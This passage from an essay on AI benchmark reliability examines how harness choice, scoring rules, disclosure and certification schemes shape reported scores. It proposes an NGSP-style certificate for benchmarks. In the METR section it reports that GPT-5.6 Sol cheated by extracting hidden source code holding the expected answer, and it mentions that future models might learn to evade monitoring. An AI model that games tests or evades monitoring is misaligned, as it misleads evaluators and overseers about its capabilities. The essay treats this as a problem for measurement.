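The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best from each harness, achieved at different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points. In their data-leak study, the Singaporean and Korean institutes' results differed by at most 23 points, and some of that difference may also have come from their separate harnesses.

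Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses is faulty. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI had argued for those features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness, where it had to work out the game again after every move. The score rose to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's own products.

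That argument is good if the reader wants to know what a customer will get, but weaker for comparing companies, since each developer would choose the settings that give its own model the best score. NGSP's rules support OpenAI's position on the first point, because they require manufacturers to run a kit as a customer would, with the reagent lots and software settings that customers receive. But NGSP then compares the results with a reference method, which ARC-AGI-3 lacks.

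Mixing the two kinds of score has caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures were 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9 percent figure.

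Researchers have measured harness effects on other benchmarks, with mixed results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting moved a model's score on a customer-service benchmark by up to 27 points. That difference was only four tasks out of 15, and repeating a run with the same settings could shift the score by 13 points.

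*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the harness mattered much less. Across many benchmarks, the range of scores due to the choice of model was 5.2 times the range due to the choice of harness. These findings are compatible because the best and worst models in a large comparison are far apart, but two leading models may differ by only a few points, so a change of harness can easily reverse their order.

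The risk also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different harnesses rank the same models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. A certifier would therefore have to measure the harness's effect on rankings for each benchmark.

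It would also need several models to do so. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran each model in seven harnesses and found that, on one measure of success, stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses. The pattern disappeared when only full marks counted as success.

### Three results from the same runs

A scoring rule can matter even more than a harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

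| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same model, tasks and attempts, so the scoring rule alone changed the result at least 24-fold. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two competent testers with the same recordings could publish very different results, each accurate under its own rule. METR's usual rule also depends on catching the cheating, so a tester that missed some of it would report a higher figure.

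### What a model developer could certify

A medical laboratory rejects a specimen with a missing label. An AI tester similarly needs the developer to state the exact model version, its settings and which safeguards were active.

Recent disputes show why each item matters. TNW reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one. It also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed in any revision.

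Safeguards matter because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. METR received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions.

The label should also describe how much access the tester had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels.

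| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values and train the model on the tester's own data | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of internal states, and free choice of how to train it | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

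They believe these levels match the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", which the EU's Code of Practice uses for appropriate access. They classify both a version without safety training and a view of the model's written reasoning as the shallowest kind of model access. METR's access to Sol was therefore shallow in that sense, though generous by current standards. METR says that finding out whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

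A tester with deeper access, who can see some of a model's internal values, may be able to work out the model's size and design, and a leak could help competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers a controlled connection.

The label should also state the testing time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but UK AISI and another tester, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

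Finally, readers need to know who could stop publication. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that were based on private information. METR warns the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

### Checklists and official guidance

Existing guidance covers many of these details, but it is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft aims to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. ExecutiveGov reports that a companion publication recommends statistical models that measure uncertainty more precisely and can show how a benchmark's composition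 affects results. Harbor's comparison of AI models and harnesses used a statistical model of this type.

Critics wanted the draft to do more. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 other organizations in a comment, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, that asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. The Box Commons, a little-known group, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address certification tests, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. That criticism applies most directly to kit-style certificates, since a practice that is good enough for research may be too loose when a company's insurance depends on the score.

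In August 2026, NIST asked for comments on a second draft, AI 200-2. It covers a wider range of systems, from simple statistical models to agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The International Network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. UK AISI says the document builds on NIST's draft and explains how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring criteria comparable, and record results in logs. It is written for outside testers, so in CLIA's terms it covers laboratories, not kit manufacturers. AEF-1, a standard that Charnock and colleagues describe, also applies to outside tests and sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to measure the property in question.

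Digital Applied's short checklist tells buyers to find out who ran the test, on which version and at what effort, how the test's maker checked the tasks, and whether the rankings held after the maker's corrections. These are sensible questions, but buyers often cannot find the answers. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW looked in Astra's safety documentation for details of an internal test of false statements and could not find even the number of questions.

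### A certificate modelled on NGSP's

A certificate would require the maker to submit its tool to someone else. The table shows how NGSP's main terms might carry over.

| NGSP certificate for an HbA1c kit | Certificate for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Names the instrument, reagent lots and calibrator lots | Names the versions of the tasks, harness and scoring program |
| 40 patient samples, from low to high | A panel of frozen models, from weak to strong |
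| A reference laboratory measures the same samples | An independent organization does a reference run on the same models |
| 36 of 40 results within 5 percent | Every model's score within a fixed tolerance |
| One year, or until a major change | Until any change to the tasks or software |

The panel could consist of eight open-weight models, whose files never change. The benchmark's maker and the reference organization would each install the software separately and run every model five times. For a benchmark of 500 tasks and a model that solves half of them, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of at most

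√(2 × 0.25 / (500 × 5)) = 1.4 percentage points

Suppose all eight models must meet a tolerance of 5 points. If the maker's installation shifts every score by the same amount, the chance of failing is as follows.

| Shift in every score | Chance of failing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 3 points | 48% |
| 5 points | 99.6% |
| 10 points | almost 100% |

A sound tool would rarely fail by chance, and the 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 would almost always be detected. A maker that offers two harnesses could get a certificate for each. NGSP does something similar for kits with several applications. One set of samples covers all the applications, and each extra analysis costs $500.

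Some organizations already do an informal reference run. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. It also found and fixed faults in Harbor, the shared software it used.

Agreement between two runs would not expose a broken task, because the task is equally broken in both. If certification required only that agreement, SWE-bench Pro could have passed with 30 percent of its tasks broken. The certifier would also need to have experts examine randomly chosen tasks, including ones that models usually pass. Suppose they examine 150 tasks, and the benchmark passes if no more than three are broken. A benchmark with 1 percent of its tasks broken would have about a 94 percent chance of passing. With 5 percent broken, the chance would be about 5 percent, and with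 30 percent broken, it would practically never pass. Experts would still disagree about some tasks, as OpenAI's two reviews did.

The certifier could test the scoring program separately by feeding it recorded attempts, some honest and some that involve known kinds of cheating, and checking that it marks each one as the maker's published rule requires. This works on the same principle as a known-answer model but costs much less, because nobody has to train a model.

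Cost is the main objection to renewing the certificate after every change. One pass through ARC-AGI-3 with Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Running eight such models five times each would cost nearly $700,000 even at the lowest price, compared with $4,500 for an NGSP certificate. Older open-weight models would be far cheaper, and a small software change might need only a sample of the tasks. But weaker models may not use the features that matter most to the newest ones. For example, a panel of models without long hidden reasoning would not have shown the effect of deleting that reasoning.

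### No reference method and a short life

NGSP has a reference method against which a kit's error can be measured. A reference run of a benchmark uses the same tool it is meant to check, so it can reveal a faulty installation but cannot determine whether Astra's true score on ARC-AGI-3 is 62.7 or 99.9 percent.

A certifier could pick one harness by convention. NGSP's scale is also a convention, but the diabetes trial linked it to patients' later complications. No comparable evidence shows how many more real attacks become possible when a model's score on a hacking benchmark rises from 40 to 50 percent. The number of hours a task takes a person is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it doesn't measure real-world outcomes either. METR's own measurement of Sol was too uncertain, so it relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of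 other models.

Benchmarks also lose their usefulness quickly. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months before abandoning it. When Epoch released the corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, the best model scored 88 percent on the hardest tier, and by September OpenAI was claiming 98 percent for Astra. A one-year certificate would have outlasted FrontierMath's usefulness for comparing leading models. Certificates would have to end early if scores approached the maximum or if models turned out to have been exposed to the answers.

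Keeping benchmark tasks private slows leaks, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. An outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, so outsiders largely have to rely on Epoch to find errors. A certifier could examine private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the percentage that were broken.
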